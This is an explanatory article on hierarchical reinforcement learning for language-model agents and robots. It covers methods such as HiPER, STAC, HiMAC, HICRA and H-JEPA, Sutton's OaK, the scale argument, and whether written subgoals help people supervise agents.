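Training can also focus on the lower level. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Multi², a system in which one model learns from examples to write subgoals. A second model learns to act on them, first from recorded data and then by reinforcement learning, while the first model stays fixed.

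Some robots divide the work in a similar way. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), a planning model gives instructions in words to a motor policy, which turns each instruction and the camera images into movements. To sort rubbish, for example, the planner can look up the local recycling rules, work out which bin each object belongs in and tell the motor policy what to do next. A system like this would still be hierarchical if both levels learned only from recorded examples, but it would not use hierarchical reinforcement learning.

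### Whether web agents fail at planning or at execution

Separating the levels lets researchers test which one causes an agent's failures. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and its opening hours. In their system, a language model writes a list of subgoals and then tries to achieve each one through actions such as clicking and filling in forms. Another model call checks whether the subgoal has been met. If the agent keeps failing, it can revise its plan once. The system relies on instructions, with no further training.

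The most informative test replaced the models' plans with plans based on expert annotations, which the researchers had checked and corrected. With these plans, GPT-5 nano, the best of the three models, completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. If poor planning were the main problem, the replacement plans should have solved most of it.

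About 34% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a web address directly, the page did not exist 32% of the time. In one case, the agent needed to filter job listings by the safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

The model's own plans had weaknesses too. They contained 5.5 subgoals on average, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan. Using a formal planning language reduced that share to 15% and the average number of subgoals to 4.4.

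Revising the plan after a failed attempt substantially improved success, even though the new plans resembled the human ones less. By then the agent had seen more of the website, so it could choose subgoals it was able to carry out. As with the robot that drops wine glasses, whether a plan is good depends on what the lower level can do.

The study covers small, inexpensive models from 2025 that read pages as text, so its success rates are a poor guide to how the leading agents of late 2026 perform. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, and its verdicts matched the researchers' in 43 of the 50 cases they checked. The result is good evidence that a better plan isn't enough when execution is weak, and it gives developers a reason to train both levels.

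### How HiPER trains planning and acting together

HiPER, the method that Peng and colleagues introduced, trains a single language model to plan and act. On every turn, the model writes three things in order:

1. **A decision to keep or switch:** the model either keeps its current subgoal or replaces it.
2. **The subgoal:** if the model keeps the subgoal, it copies the old text. If it switches, it writes a new one.
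3. **An action:** the model chooses a primitive action based on the situation and the subgoal.

Suppose the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. The model might write "find a cup" and keep that subgoal while it looks in several places. Once it has the cup, it can switch to "clean the cup". Each subgoal works like an option with a learned stopping rule, except that the model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed list.

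A flat method might give the same credit to every token in a successful attempt. HiPER calculates credit separately for the three parts, using two learned values. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it writes a new subgoal in state $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,g)$ is its expected return while pursuing subgoal $g$.

If a subgoal lasts $k$ turns, its basic credit is

$$A^{\text{subgoal}} = r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k} + \gamma^k V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+k}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_t)$$

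This treats all the turns spent on a subgoal as one decision, like the update for a completed option. Suppose the expected return was 0.4 when the model wrote "find a cup" and 0.7 five turns later, when it had the cup. With no discount and no reward in between, the subgoal's credit is the difference, 0.3.

Each action gets credit for the change during a single turn:

$$A^{\text{action}} = r_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g)$$

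Here $V^{\text{next}}$ is the value of continuing with the subgoal or, if the agent switches on the next turn, the value of writing a new one. The full method also adds a declining share of later changes to the credit for subgoals and actions.

The credit for keeping or switching compares the two values directly:

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q-\beta)\big[V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g)\big]$$

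Here $q$ is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept the subgoal, and $\beta$ is the probability it gave to switching. Suppose the agent already has the cup, so a new subgoal is worth 0.7 and continuing to look for a cup is worth 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.25, switching gets a credit of $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$, while keeping the old subgoal gets $-0.25 \times 0.2 = -0.05$.

HiPER gives no reward for reaching a subgoal. As in Option-Critic, all credit comes from the task reward, so reaching a subgoal increases the model's reward only if it helps with the task.

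### How much of HiPER's gain comes from the hierarchy

Peng and colleagues compared HiPER with four flat methods on ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. PPO uses a learned value to judge each action. RLOO and GRPO compare several attempts at the same task and give every token in an attempt the same credit. GiGPO also compares actions taken in the same state.

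With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, the best flat method, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. The gap was larger in tasks that required finding and placing two objects, where HiPER scored 95.5% and GiGPO 79.2%. HiPER also passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training updates, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

HiPER changes both what the model writes and how it learns, so Peng and colleagues also trained three of the flat methods to write subgoals in the same format. The table shows success on ALFWorld for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

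| Training method | Usual format | Format with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not tested | 95.3% |

PPO is the closest comparison, because HiPER builds on it. Having the model write subgoals raised PPO's success rate by 13 points, and assigning credit separately to each part added another 14. GiGPO with subgoals came within about four points of HiPER. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the model state a subgoal and decide whether to keep it, which a flat training method can also use. The subgoal format helped only after training, and it lowered the untrained model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%.

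### Subgoals that last one turn

Peng and colleagues reported that HiPER switched subgoals often at first and then learned to keep them for several turns. In October 2026, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues reported that HiPER still switched often after training on a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. On 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, it replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The average ALFWorld subgoal lasted 1.7 turns, which is close to option collapse.

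Their method, STAC, adds two small penalties to the credit for keeping or switching:

$$A^{\text{STAC}} = \bar{A}^{\text{switch}} - 0.1\,c^{\text{short}} - 0.1\,c^{\text{stale}}$$

$\bar{A}^{\text{switch}}$ is HiPER's credit for the decision, rescaled so that its average across a batch is zero. The penalty $c^{\text{short}}$ is 1 if the model replaces a subgoal after a single turn, and $c^{\text{stale}}$ is 1 if the model keeps a subgoal that has already lasted at least eight turns. Each is otherwise 0. The second penalty discourages subgoals that never end, which a fixed penalty for switching could cause.

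Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose eight turns because an episode has at most 50 turns and solved ALFWorld tasks averaged 5.6 subgoals, which leaves about nine turns per subgoal. The penalties don't change the task reward or the credit for subgoals and actions.

STAC reduced the share of turns with such early switches to 7% in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. With STAC, subgoals lasted an average of 4.0 turns in ALFWorld and 2.9 in WebShop. The table gives average success over three training runs, using the best version of the model from each run.

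| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3 0.6B | WebShop, Qwen3 0.6B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 1B | WebShop, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, flat | 37.5% | 44.7% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| GiGPO, flat | 59.1% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| HiPER | 83.3% | 61.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| STAC | 91.4% | 69.3% | 52.1% | 17.6% |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved most in tasks with two objects, where success rose from 23% to 81%, though HiPER's results in these tasks varied widely between runs. The penalty for early switching gave most of the improvement on its own, reaching 89.2% on ALFWorld. The penalty for stale subgoals alone reached 84.1%, about the same as HiPER.

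HiPER's large lead over the flat methods is harder to interpret. Its ALFWorld subgoals lasted less than two turns on average, so long-lasting subgoals can't explain most of that lead. In one run, only 1.6% of the model's outputs still followed the required format at the end of training, yet it succeeded in 81% of tasks. Better credit for individual actions may explain part of the difference, because HiPER had a learned value function and the flat methods in this comparison did not. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues did not test PPO, a flat method that has one.

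The comparison between HiPER and STAC isolates the effect of longer subgoals better, but three runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The gain on ALFWorld was 8.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly 0 to 16. At the end of training the gain was 7.8 points, and the interval included zero. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty using ALFWorld results from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model. They did not test whether simply forbidding a switch after one turn would work just as well, and they turned off HiPER's own penalties for keeping a subgoal.

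The gain was much larger with Llama, at 23.5 points on ALFWorld, and every STAC run there beat every HiPER run. But it was only 3.9 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All these models are much smaller than those in leading agents. The larger models may keep useful subgoals without a penalty, or they may fail in other ways.

### Writing the whole plan in advance

HiPER can change its plan on any turn, whereas *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the full list of subgoals before the first action. The model then works through the list, writing a special marker to flag each subgoal as complete. If it spends too long on one subgoal, the attempt ends with a penalty.

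Training alternates between the two levels. The model first writes several plans for a task and tries to carry out each one, and training reinforces the plans that led to higher rewards. The model then makes several attempts to follow the best plan, and training reinforces the better attempts. Because these attempts share a plan, differences in reward reflect how well the model carried it out.

As the lower level learns, the result of a given subgoal changes, a problem HIRO also addressed. Jin and colleagues train one level at a time so that each can adapt while the other stays the same. However, both levels use the same network, so training one can still change the other.

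With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HiMAC succeeded in 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.4% of WebShop tasks. HiPER reached 95.3% and 71.4% with a model of the same size. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't establish which method is better. But a fixed plan may suit shopping, where the instructions list the requirements from the start. In household tasks, the agent often has to find out where things are before it can plan well.

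Written subgoals can also reduce how much an agent has to read. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe a method called HIPIF that replaces the record of each completed subgoal with a short summary. This is a form of state abstraction, because the agent no longer needs to know which drawers it opened while looking for a cup, as long as the summary includes everything that matters later.

### Extra credit for planning phrases

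Language models that solve mathematics problems write long chains of reasoning with no required format for subgoals. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a hierarchy develops anyway. They distinguish planning tokens, such as those in "let's try a different approach", from execution tokens, which carry out calculations and other routine steps.

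To find the planning tokens, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They reasoned that a phrase such as "let's consider the case" is useful in many problems, while a particular calculation is not.

During reinforcement learning, the models often became more certain about execution tokens first. They then used more varied planning phrases, while their accuracy and the length of their solutions increased. Planning errors, as classified by another language model, also fell more than other errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first master routine steps and then improve mainly by learning to plan, although the first phase was short or absent in stronger models.

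Their method, HICRA, therefore changes the credit that GRPO gives to planning tokens:

$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

The credit $A$ is the reward for a solution minus the average reward for the group of attempts at that problem. Execution tokens receive $A$ unchanged. Planning tokens receive 0.6 in a successful solution with $A = 0.5$ and −0.4 in a failed one with $A = -0.5$, so they lose less credit than execution tokens when a solution fails.

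This rule encourages planning language in general, whether the plans are good or bad. If half the attempts succeed and all contain the same planning phrase, ordinary credit for the phrase averages zero, while HICRA's averages 0.1. Wang and colleagues see this as useful exploration, since it keeps the model trying varied strategies.

HICRA improved most of the results for the Qwen models. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% with HICRA and 68.5% with GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, it scored slightly lower with HICRA, at 72.0% compared with 72.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, HICRA did better on four of six tests and worse on the other two. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes HICRA as significantly better than flat credit assignment, but the Llama results do not support that general a claim.

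HICRA is also only loosely hierarchical. The model still has one policy that chooses one token at a time. No subgoal lasts for a set stretch of text, and nothing calls a sub-policy. An earlier method, ArCHer, is closer to hierarchical reinforcement learning. According to another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), ArCHer learns values for whole utterances in a dialogue and uses them to train the choice of individual tokens.

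The web-agent study found that execution was the main obstacle, while Wang and colleagues emphasize planning. Their tasks differ enough to explain the contrast. A model that already does algebra reliably gains most from choosing a better approach, but a web agent with a good plan can still click the wrong button.

### Reinforcement learning on internal activations

The clearest evidence for sub-policies inside a network comes from small models that choose movements instead of words. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict the next action also learns longer-lasting behaviour that reinforcement learning can use.

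In the first task, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. It has to visit certain colours in order. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. In the second task, a simulated ant has to visit four colours on a smaller grid by controlling its eight joints.

The researchers first trained a sequence model on recordings of skilled agents doing easier versions of these tasks. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels. On the grid, the recorded sequences had six colours, made up of three familiar pairs, while the test had twelve colours, with the pairs in a new order. The ant's recordings covered three colours and its test covered four, including a colour-to-colour step that was absent from the recordings.

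Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the sequence model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller changes the activity $h$ in the middle of the model at each step:

$$h \leftarrow h + U_t h$$

The matrix $U_t$ depends on a short code $z_t$, which works like the name of a sub-policy. With one code, the model's actions might take the ant towards blue, and with another, towards red. A switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether the code changes:

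$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$$

Here $\tilde{z}_t$ is a proposed new code. When $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old code remains, and when it is near 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller learned by predicting the recorded actions using the whole recording, including what happened later. Another term in the training objective limited how much information the codes could carry.

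The switch settled close to 0 or 1 without any penalty for switching, and it changed almost exactly when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. This happened only because the sequence model was frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, a form of option collapse.

In the final stage, a new policy learned from the task reward which code to choose. Future information was no longer available, and each code stayed active until the switch changed it. The policy chose among behaviours such as "go to blue" instead of single movements. The grid test has a sequence of six subgoals, each drawn from four familiar ones. If every code worked perfectly, choosing codes at random would give the right order once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts on average. When the sequence model chose its own actions one at a time,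 it succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared their method, internal reinforcement learning, with four others:

| Method | Result after a million attempts |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate on both tasks |
| GRPO on individual actions | Failed to learn |
| CompILE, an earlier method that finds sub-policies in recordings | Failed to learn |
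| Internal reinforcement learning with a new code at every step | Failed to learn |
| Internal reinforcement learning with both networks trained together | Failed to learn |

The version that chose a new code at every step completed the sequence fairly often at the beginning, but it did not improve by learning from those successes, so better exploration alone was not enough. The full method also had far fewer decisions to credit for each success, which supports the view that hierarchy can help with credit assignment as well as exploration.

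The codes were useful but imperfect. When the researchers applied the code for one colour partway through an ant's trip, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, up from 23%. For the step between colours that was missing from the recordings, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. Success on the complete ant task is measured relative to the skilled agents that produced the recordings, which completed about 70% of test attempts.

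These tasks suit the method unusually well. Each environment had only one test sequence, made up of subgoals that appear many times in the recordings. A language model's training text contains no such fixed set of subgoals, and a useful step in a proof or program may be new. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest reasoning in language models as a next step, but their experiments don't show that a metacontroller would find equally clear sub-policies there.

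## Whether general agents need built-in hierarchy

Engineers who want one agent to handle many kinds of task can build a hierarchy into it, or train one large flat network and let any hierarchy develop during training. They can build in the sub-policies themselves, as with MaestroMotif's five skills in *NetHack*, or only the mechanism for learning them, such as options with stopping rules. The best-known proposals for general agents build in only the learning mechanism.

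### The argument from animal problem-solving

Eppe and colleagues argue for hierarchy in four steps:

1. Intelligent animals solve unfamiliar problems in a few trials, or in none.
2. They do so through abstractions that they can recombine, intrinsic motivation (such as curiosity and play), and mental simulation at several levels of detail.
3. Each of these mechanisms already exists in some artificial system.
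4. The missing step is therefore to combine them in one agent.

The crow's three-stage tool task supports the first step, although the crow had practised related problems. Eppe and colleagues also mention a human weakness called functional fixedness, the tendency to use an object only for its usual purpose. People reuse known solutions well but find it harder to discover new analogies.

The second step is less secure. The evidence includes Edward Tolman's finding that rats reached a reward in a maze faster if they had visited the maze before, even if that first visit was unrewarded. The rats had evidently learned the layout and could plan with it. But a flat agent with a map could do the same, so the result supports mental simulation more than hierarchy. Eppe and colleagues acknowledge that many of the theories they draw on are controversial. They reason that a mechanism that helps machines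 probably helps animals too, and vice versa. This is a sensible way to choose which mechanisms to try, but it doesn't show that a machine needs them.

For the third step, they surveyed 50 papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning. Only nine used curiosity or rewarded the agent for learning diverse skills, and only one used mental simulation at more than one level. They suggest that multi-level simulation is rare because a high-level model predicts the results of sub-policies, and those results keep changing until the lower level has finished learning. The problem with curiosity is that an agent rewarded for being surprised may sit in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the picture.

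These counts show what researchers had tried by 2022, not what works. The conclusion also assumes that each mechanism is already good enough and only the combination is missing. For example, if learned world models are too inaccurate for long plans, connecting them to a curious hierarchical agent won't fix them.

### The crow comparison in 2026

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Eppe and colleagues knew of no system that trained a hierarchical policy by simulating its behaviour at several levels. Later in 2022, Director came close by training both of its policies inside a world model, although the model predicted only one step at a time. AgentOWL also learns partly inside a world model. To deal with its changing lower level, Piriyakulkij and colleagues have it request a new subgoal only when its existing options for a goal have stopped changing and still aren't good enough.

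Eppe and colleagues also wrote that no artificial system had matched the crow in continuous space. Like the crow, the robot arm in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* first had to move away from its goal, and it succeeded in moving a cup or a box in most attempts. It had learned from about 130 hours of recorded robot movements, but had not practised these tasks or trained in those surroundings.

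The crow's problem was harder because the crow, unlike the arm, had to use one tool to get another and remember a stage it could not see. The arm's planner also received a picture of the finished result. The experiment therefore narrows the gap that Eppe and colleagues described, but it doesn't test whether a robot in 2026 could solve the crow's problem.

Combining hierarchy with other abilities in one agent also remains a concern. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties for an agent that keeps learning throughout one uninterrupted life. One is the ability to build plans from reusable subplans on different time scales and to run several at once. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten properties. But they don't claim that the properties are necessary, and their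 strict setting excludes most existing tests because those tests reset the environment between attempts or tell the agent when a new task begins.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

Richard Sutton, who introduced options with Precup and Singh, now proposes a general agent built around them. OaK stands for "options and knowledge", where knowledge means the agent's predictions about what its options will do. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the agent learns continually, and each learned weight has its own adjustable learning rate. The agent also creates new abstractions in five steps:

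1. It constructs a feature, a number that describes some aspect of the situation.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects.
5. It plans with the model.

In the four rooms, the feature might be 1 in the east doorway and 0 elsewhere. The agent would then learn an option for reaching the doorway and use it in later plans. Sutton compares this process to a baby at play, who moves from toy to toy and invents small problems, such as making a sound happen again.

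Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the last four steps. Their main addition is that an option should take account of the real task's rewards on the way to its subgoal. It maximises the rewards it collects plus a final value for the state $s$ where it stops:

$$z(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w} - w)\,x(s)$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the state's value, $x(s)$ is the feature, and $w$ is the feature's weight in that estimate. The higher weight $\bar{w}$ gives the option a bonus for stopping where the feature is high.

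Suppose the direct route to a doorway takes 8 steps, with a penalty of 1 on each of steps 3 to 5, while a detour takes 12 steps with no penalties. All value estimates are still 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. With $\bar{w} = 1$, the direct route is worth about −1.98 and the detour 0.90, so the option learns the detour. With $\bar{w} = 100$, the direct route is worth about 90.3 and the detour 89.5, so the option learns the direct route because the bonus now outweighs the penalties.

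In a grid of two rooms with a penalty area, planning was much faster with an option that avoided the penalties than with single moves alone, but an option that took the shortest path to the doorway made planning slower than having no option. The agent learned its models during 50,000 random steps, although about 20,000 were enough for nearly optimal plans.

In a version of the four rooms, planning was again fastest with the options that respected the task's rewards. They beat shortest-path options, options based on slow directions and options from Option-Critic. But planning with single moves alone ended slightly ahead of every method. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final difference may not be meaningful, because they measured the planner's estimates rather than the rewards an agent earned. The comparison also counted only planning computations, so it doesn't show that an agent would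 need less experience overall.

The researchers themselves chose the doorways as features and ran the steps one after another. The experiments therefore leave out feature construction, the step that would let an agent decide for itself what is worth achieving, and do not show that all the steps can run together. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he had no large-scale examples of OaK. He said this was because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Neural networks that keep learning can forget old skills or gradually lose the ability to learn new ones.

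In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. They aim to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. So far, the evidence for OaK comes from small grid environments.

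### LeCun's hierarchy of world models

Yann LeCun also wants agents that plan at several levels, but he starts from prediction rather than reward. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) name planning complex action sequences as one of three main challenges for human-like AI and say it requires hierarchical representations of plans. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) gives the example of a ten-year-old who can learn to clear the dinner table in one attempt.

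In LeCun's design, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The world model is a hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture, or H-JEPA. It predicts compressed descriptions of future states instead of images, and each higher level predicts further ahead with less detail. A planner choosing a robot's route through a maze can ignore the exact position of the robot's legs several seconds from now, which would be very hard to predict.

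Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, built and tested such a system with LeCun. Each prediction at one level covers twice as much time as a prediction at the level below. The top-level planner looks for macro-actions that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{z}_H - g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the last state it predicts and $g$ is the goal, both in the top level's description. As in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. The lower planner translates its own predictions into the higher level's description before comparing them with the subgoal, so it doesn't have to match details that the higher level leaves out. The earlier system used the same description at every level.

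In a maze with the simulated ant, flat planning succeeded 18% of the time, while three-level planning succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation. The improvement could have come from dividing the route into shorter parts or from a better measure of distance to the goal. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave a flat planner a higher level's distance measure without letting that level set subgoals. The table shows success with the best such measure in each model.

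| Levels in the model | Flat planner with a higher level's distance measure | Full hierarchical planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 63.3% |

In this maze, most of the two-level agent's gain over flat planning came from the distance measure. With three levels, the measure alone added little, and the agent needed the subgoals as well. A system with three time scales but one shared description did about half as well as the full version.

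The benefit did not extend to pushing a T-shaped block, where three levels performed poorly, probably because the recorded episodes were short and provided too few long examples for the higher levels. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned arm movements with recorded expert movements, without running the plans on a robot. The recordings had different backgrounds, and at first the model represented the background but not the arm. It worked only after the researchers also trained it to predict which action had led from one state to the next.

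H-JEPA has thus been tested further than OaK, but it addresses a narrower problem. It learns from recordings and receives a picture of its goal, so it doesn't have to explore, find a rare reward or keep learning during use.

### The argument from scale

The best-known argument against building in structure also comes from Sutton. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argues that methods that improve with more computing power eventually do much better than methods that rely on researchers' knowledge. For example, vision systems that learned how to process images overtook systems that people had programmed to detect edges. According to The Tech, Sutton thinks building in knowledge is satisfying in the short term but later holds progress back.

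By this argument, a designer's division of a task will help most when experience and computation are scarce. Parr and Russell's maze agent learned much faster than a flat one because its program contained good advice. A flat agent with enough computation doesn't need the advice, and it isn't limited by the designer's mistakes. Training a larger model may also be a better use of a developer's time than getting several levels to learn together without option collapse.

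The strongest current example is language models trained without explicit options, which now complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a full day or longer. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, which lets them compare very different tasks. If an agent needed a separate high-level policy to stay on course through tasks this long, these models should fail well before the end.

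This measure is limited evidence about hierarchy. The time a person needs for a task doesn't measure how many decisions an agent makes or how long it must wait for useful feedback. Some agents write plans or delegate parts of a task to other models, so a successful agent may use hierarchy even if its network has no options. Language models also learn from text in which people have already divided problems into steps. Sutton regards them as both an example and a counterexample of his lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on human knowledge in their training data.

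He sees no conflict between the lesson and OaK, because OaK contains nothing specific to the world and the agent has to find its own features, subtasks and options. A critic could reply that the five-step process is a researcher's idea of how minds work, much as edge detection was an idea about how vision works. The disagreement is about whether options are a general method, like search and learning, or another piece of human knowledge that a large enough network will do better without. The objection applies more strongly to H-JEPA, whose designers fix the number of levels and the time scale of each.

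World models provide a small test of whether more computation can replace hierarchy. In the block-pushing task, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that flat planners did not match the two-level planner, even when their models had as many parameters, and that extra capacity sometimes made them worse. In three of the four simulated environments that Zhang and colleagues used, adding levels, up to three, increased success while reducing planning computation. More computation did not make up for the missing levels at this scale, but these models are tiny compared with leading language models, so the result may not hold for much larger networks.

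### Hierarchy that emerges in training

A middle position is that capable agents do need hierarchy, but training can produce it without a designer. The best evidence for this is Kobayashi and colleagues' network, which developed steerable sub-policies when trained only to predict actions. But the researchers had to add a second network with a switch before reinforcement learning could use those sub-policies, so the complete agent was partly designed.

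H-JEPA's levels are also designed, but the model learns what each level leaves out. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training small networks to recover facts about the scene from each level's representation. In the ant maze, the networks could easily recover the position of the ant's body at every level, but they recovered details of its posture less well at higher levels. In a four-room task with a distracting object that sometimes jumped to a random place, they could recover the agent's position, but not the object's, from the higher levels.

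This sorting appeared only where some things changed much faster than others. In the block-pushing and cube-moving tasks, the fastest changes were less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the higher levels left out little. Whether the sorting emerges therefore depends on the data as well as the network. If a robot's hand, tool and object all move together, a model may not learn to separate them.

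Better experiments could distinguish the three positions. Researchers would train flat and hierarchical agents of several sizes with the same data and computation, then test them on tasks longer than any they had practised. They would also search the flat agents for activity patterns that last through a whole subtask, then change those patterns to see whether the agents switch subtasks.

| Position | Advantage of designed levels as agents grow | Inside a large flat agent |
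|---|---|---|
| General agents need designed hierarchy | Remains or grows | No reliable sub-policies |
| Hierarchy emerges in training | Shrinks | Lasting patterns that control whole subtasks |
| Scale makes hierarchy unnecessary | Shrinks | Long tasks succeed without such patterns |

Performance alone can't distinguish between the last two positions, because flat agents would catch up under both. Finding lasting patterns isn't enough either, since a pattern may record which subtask is under way without controlling it. Researchers would therefore need to change the patterns and measure what the agent does next.

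If a flat agent learns from recordings of skilled agents that pursue one subgoal after another, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, its hierarchy may come from the demonstrators. A stricter test would train the flat agent only on its own trial and error. Developing sub-policies that still worked when used in a new order would then be much stronger evidence that learning alone can produce hierarchy.

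### Whether hierarchy makes agents easier to understand

Another reason to design hierarchy is that people might find a few subgoals easier to follow than thousands of small actions, though this depends on how the subgoals are represented. In *LAGO* (2026), a system of language agents, each option has a written description of its role, its goal, the tools it may use and the required format of its result, which is evaluated by a separate check. A person can read that an option is meant to "find the function that causes the error" and stop it if that is the wrong job.

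H-JEPA has a clear hierarchy, but its subgoals are lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Zhang and colleagues trained decoders to turn these lists into pictures for human viewers. The planner itself never uses the pictures. A decoded subgoal might show the ant at a corner of the maze. The decoder also has to draw the ant's legs, although the higher level keeps little information about them, so a viewer could mistake an invented pose for part of the plan.

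An agent's written subgoals aren't always a reliable guide to its behaviour either. Suppose a household agent writes "find a cup" and then opens a drawer. If the subgoal controls the action, changing it to "find a knife" should change where the agent looks. An agent that opens the same drawer regardless of the text isn't using the subgoal to choose its action. The HiPER run that succeeded in most tasks while rarely following the required format suggests that good actions don't always depend on a properly stated subgoal.

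The same test works for unreadable subgoals. Researchers can replace one list of numbers with another and check whether the ant goes to a different corner. If it does, the list controls behaviour even though nobody can read it. Being readable and controlling behaviour are therefore separate properties, and a person supervising the agent needs a subgoal to have both.

Even when a subgoal is readable and controls an agent's behaviour, it doesn't show how the agent will pursue it. The web agent that clicked the wrong "Safety" button had a sensible subgoal. Knowing the subgoal made the mistake easy to diagnose afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict the mistake. Researchers could test whether subgoals help people supervise an agent by showing one group only the agent's actions and another group both its actions and its subgoals, then comparing how often each group predicts the next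 mistake.
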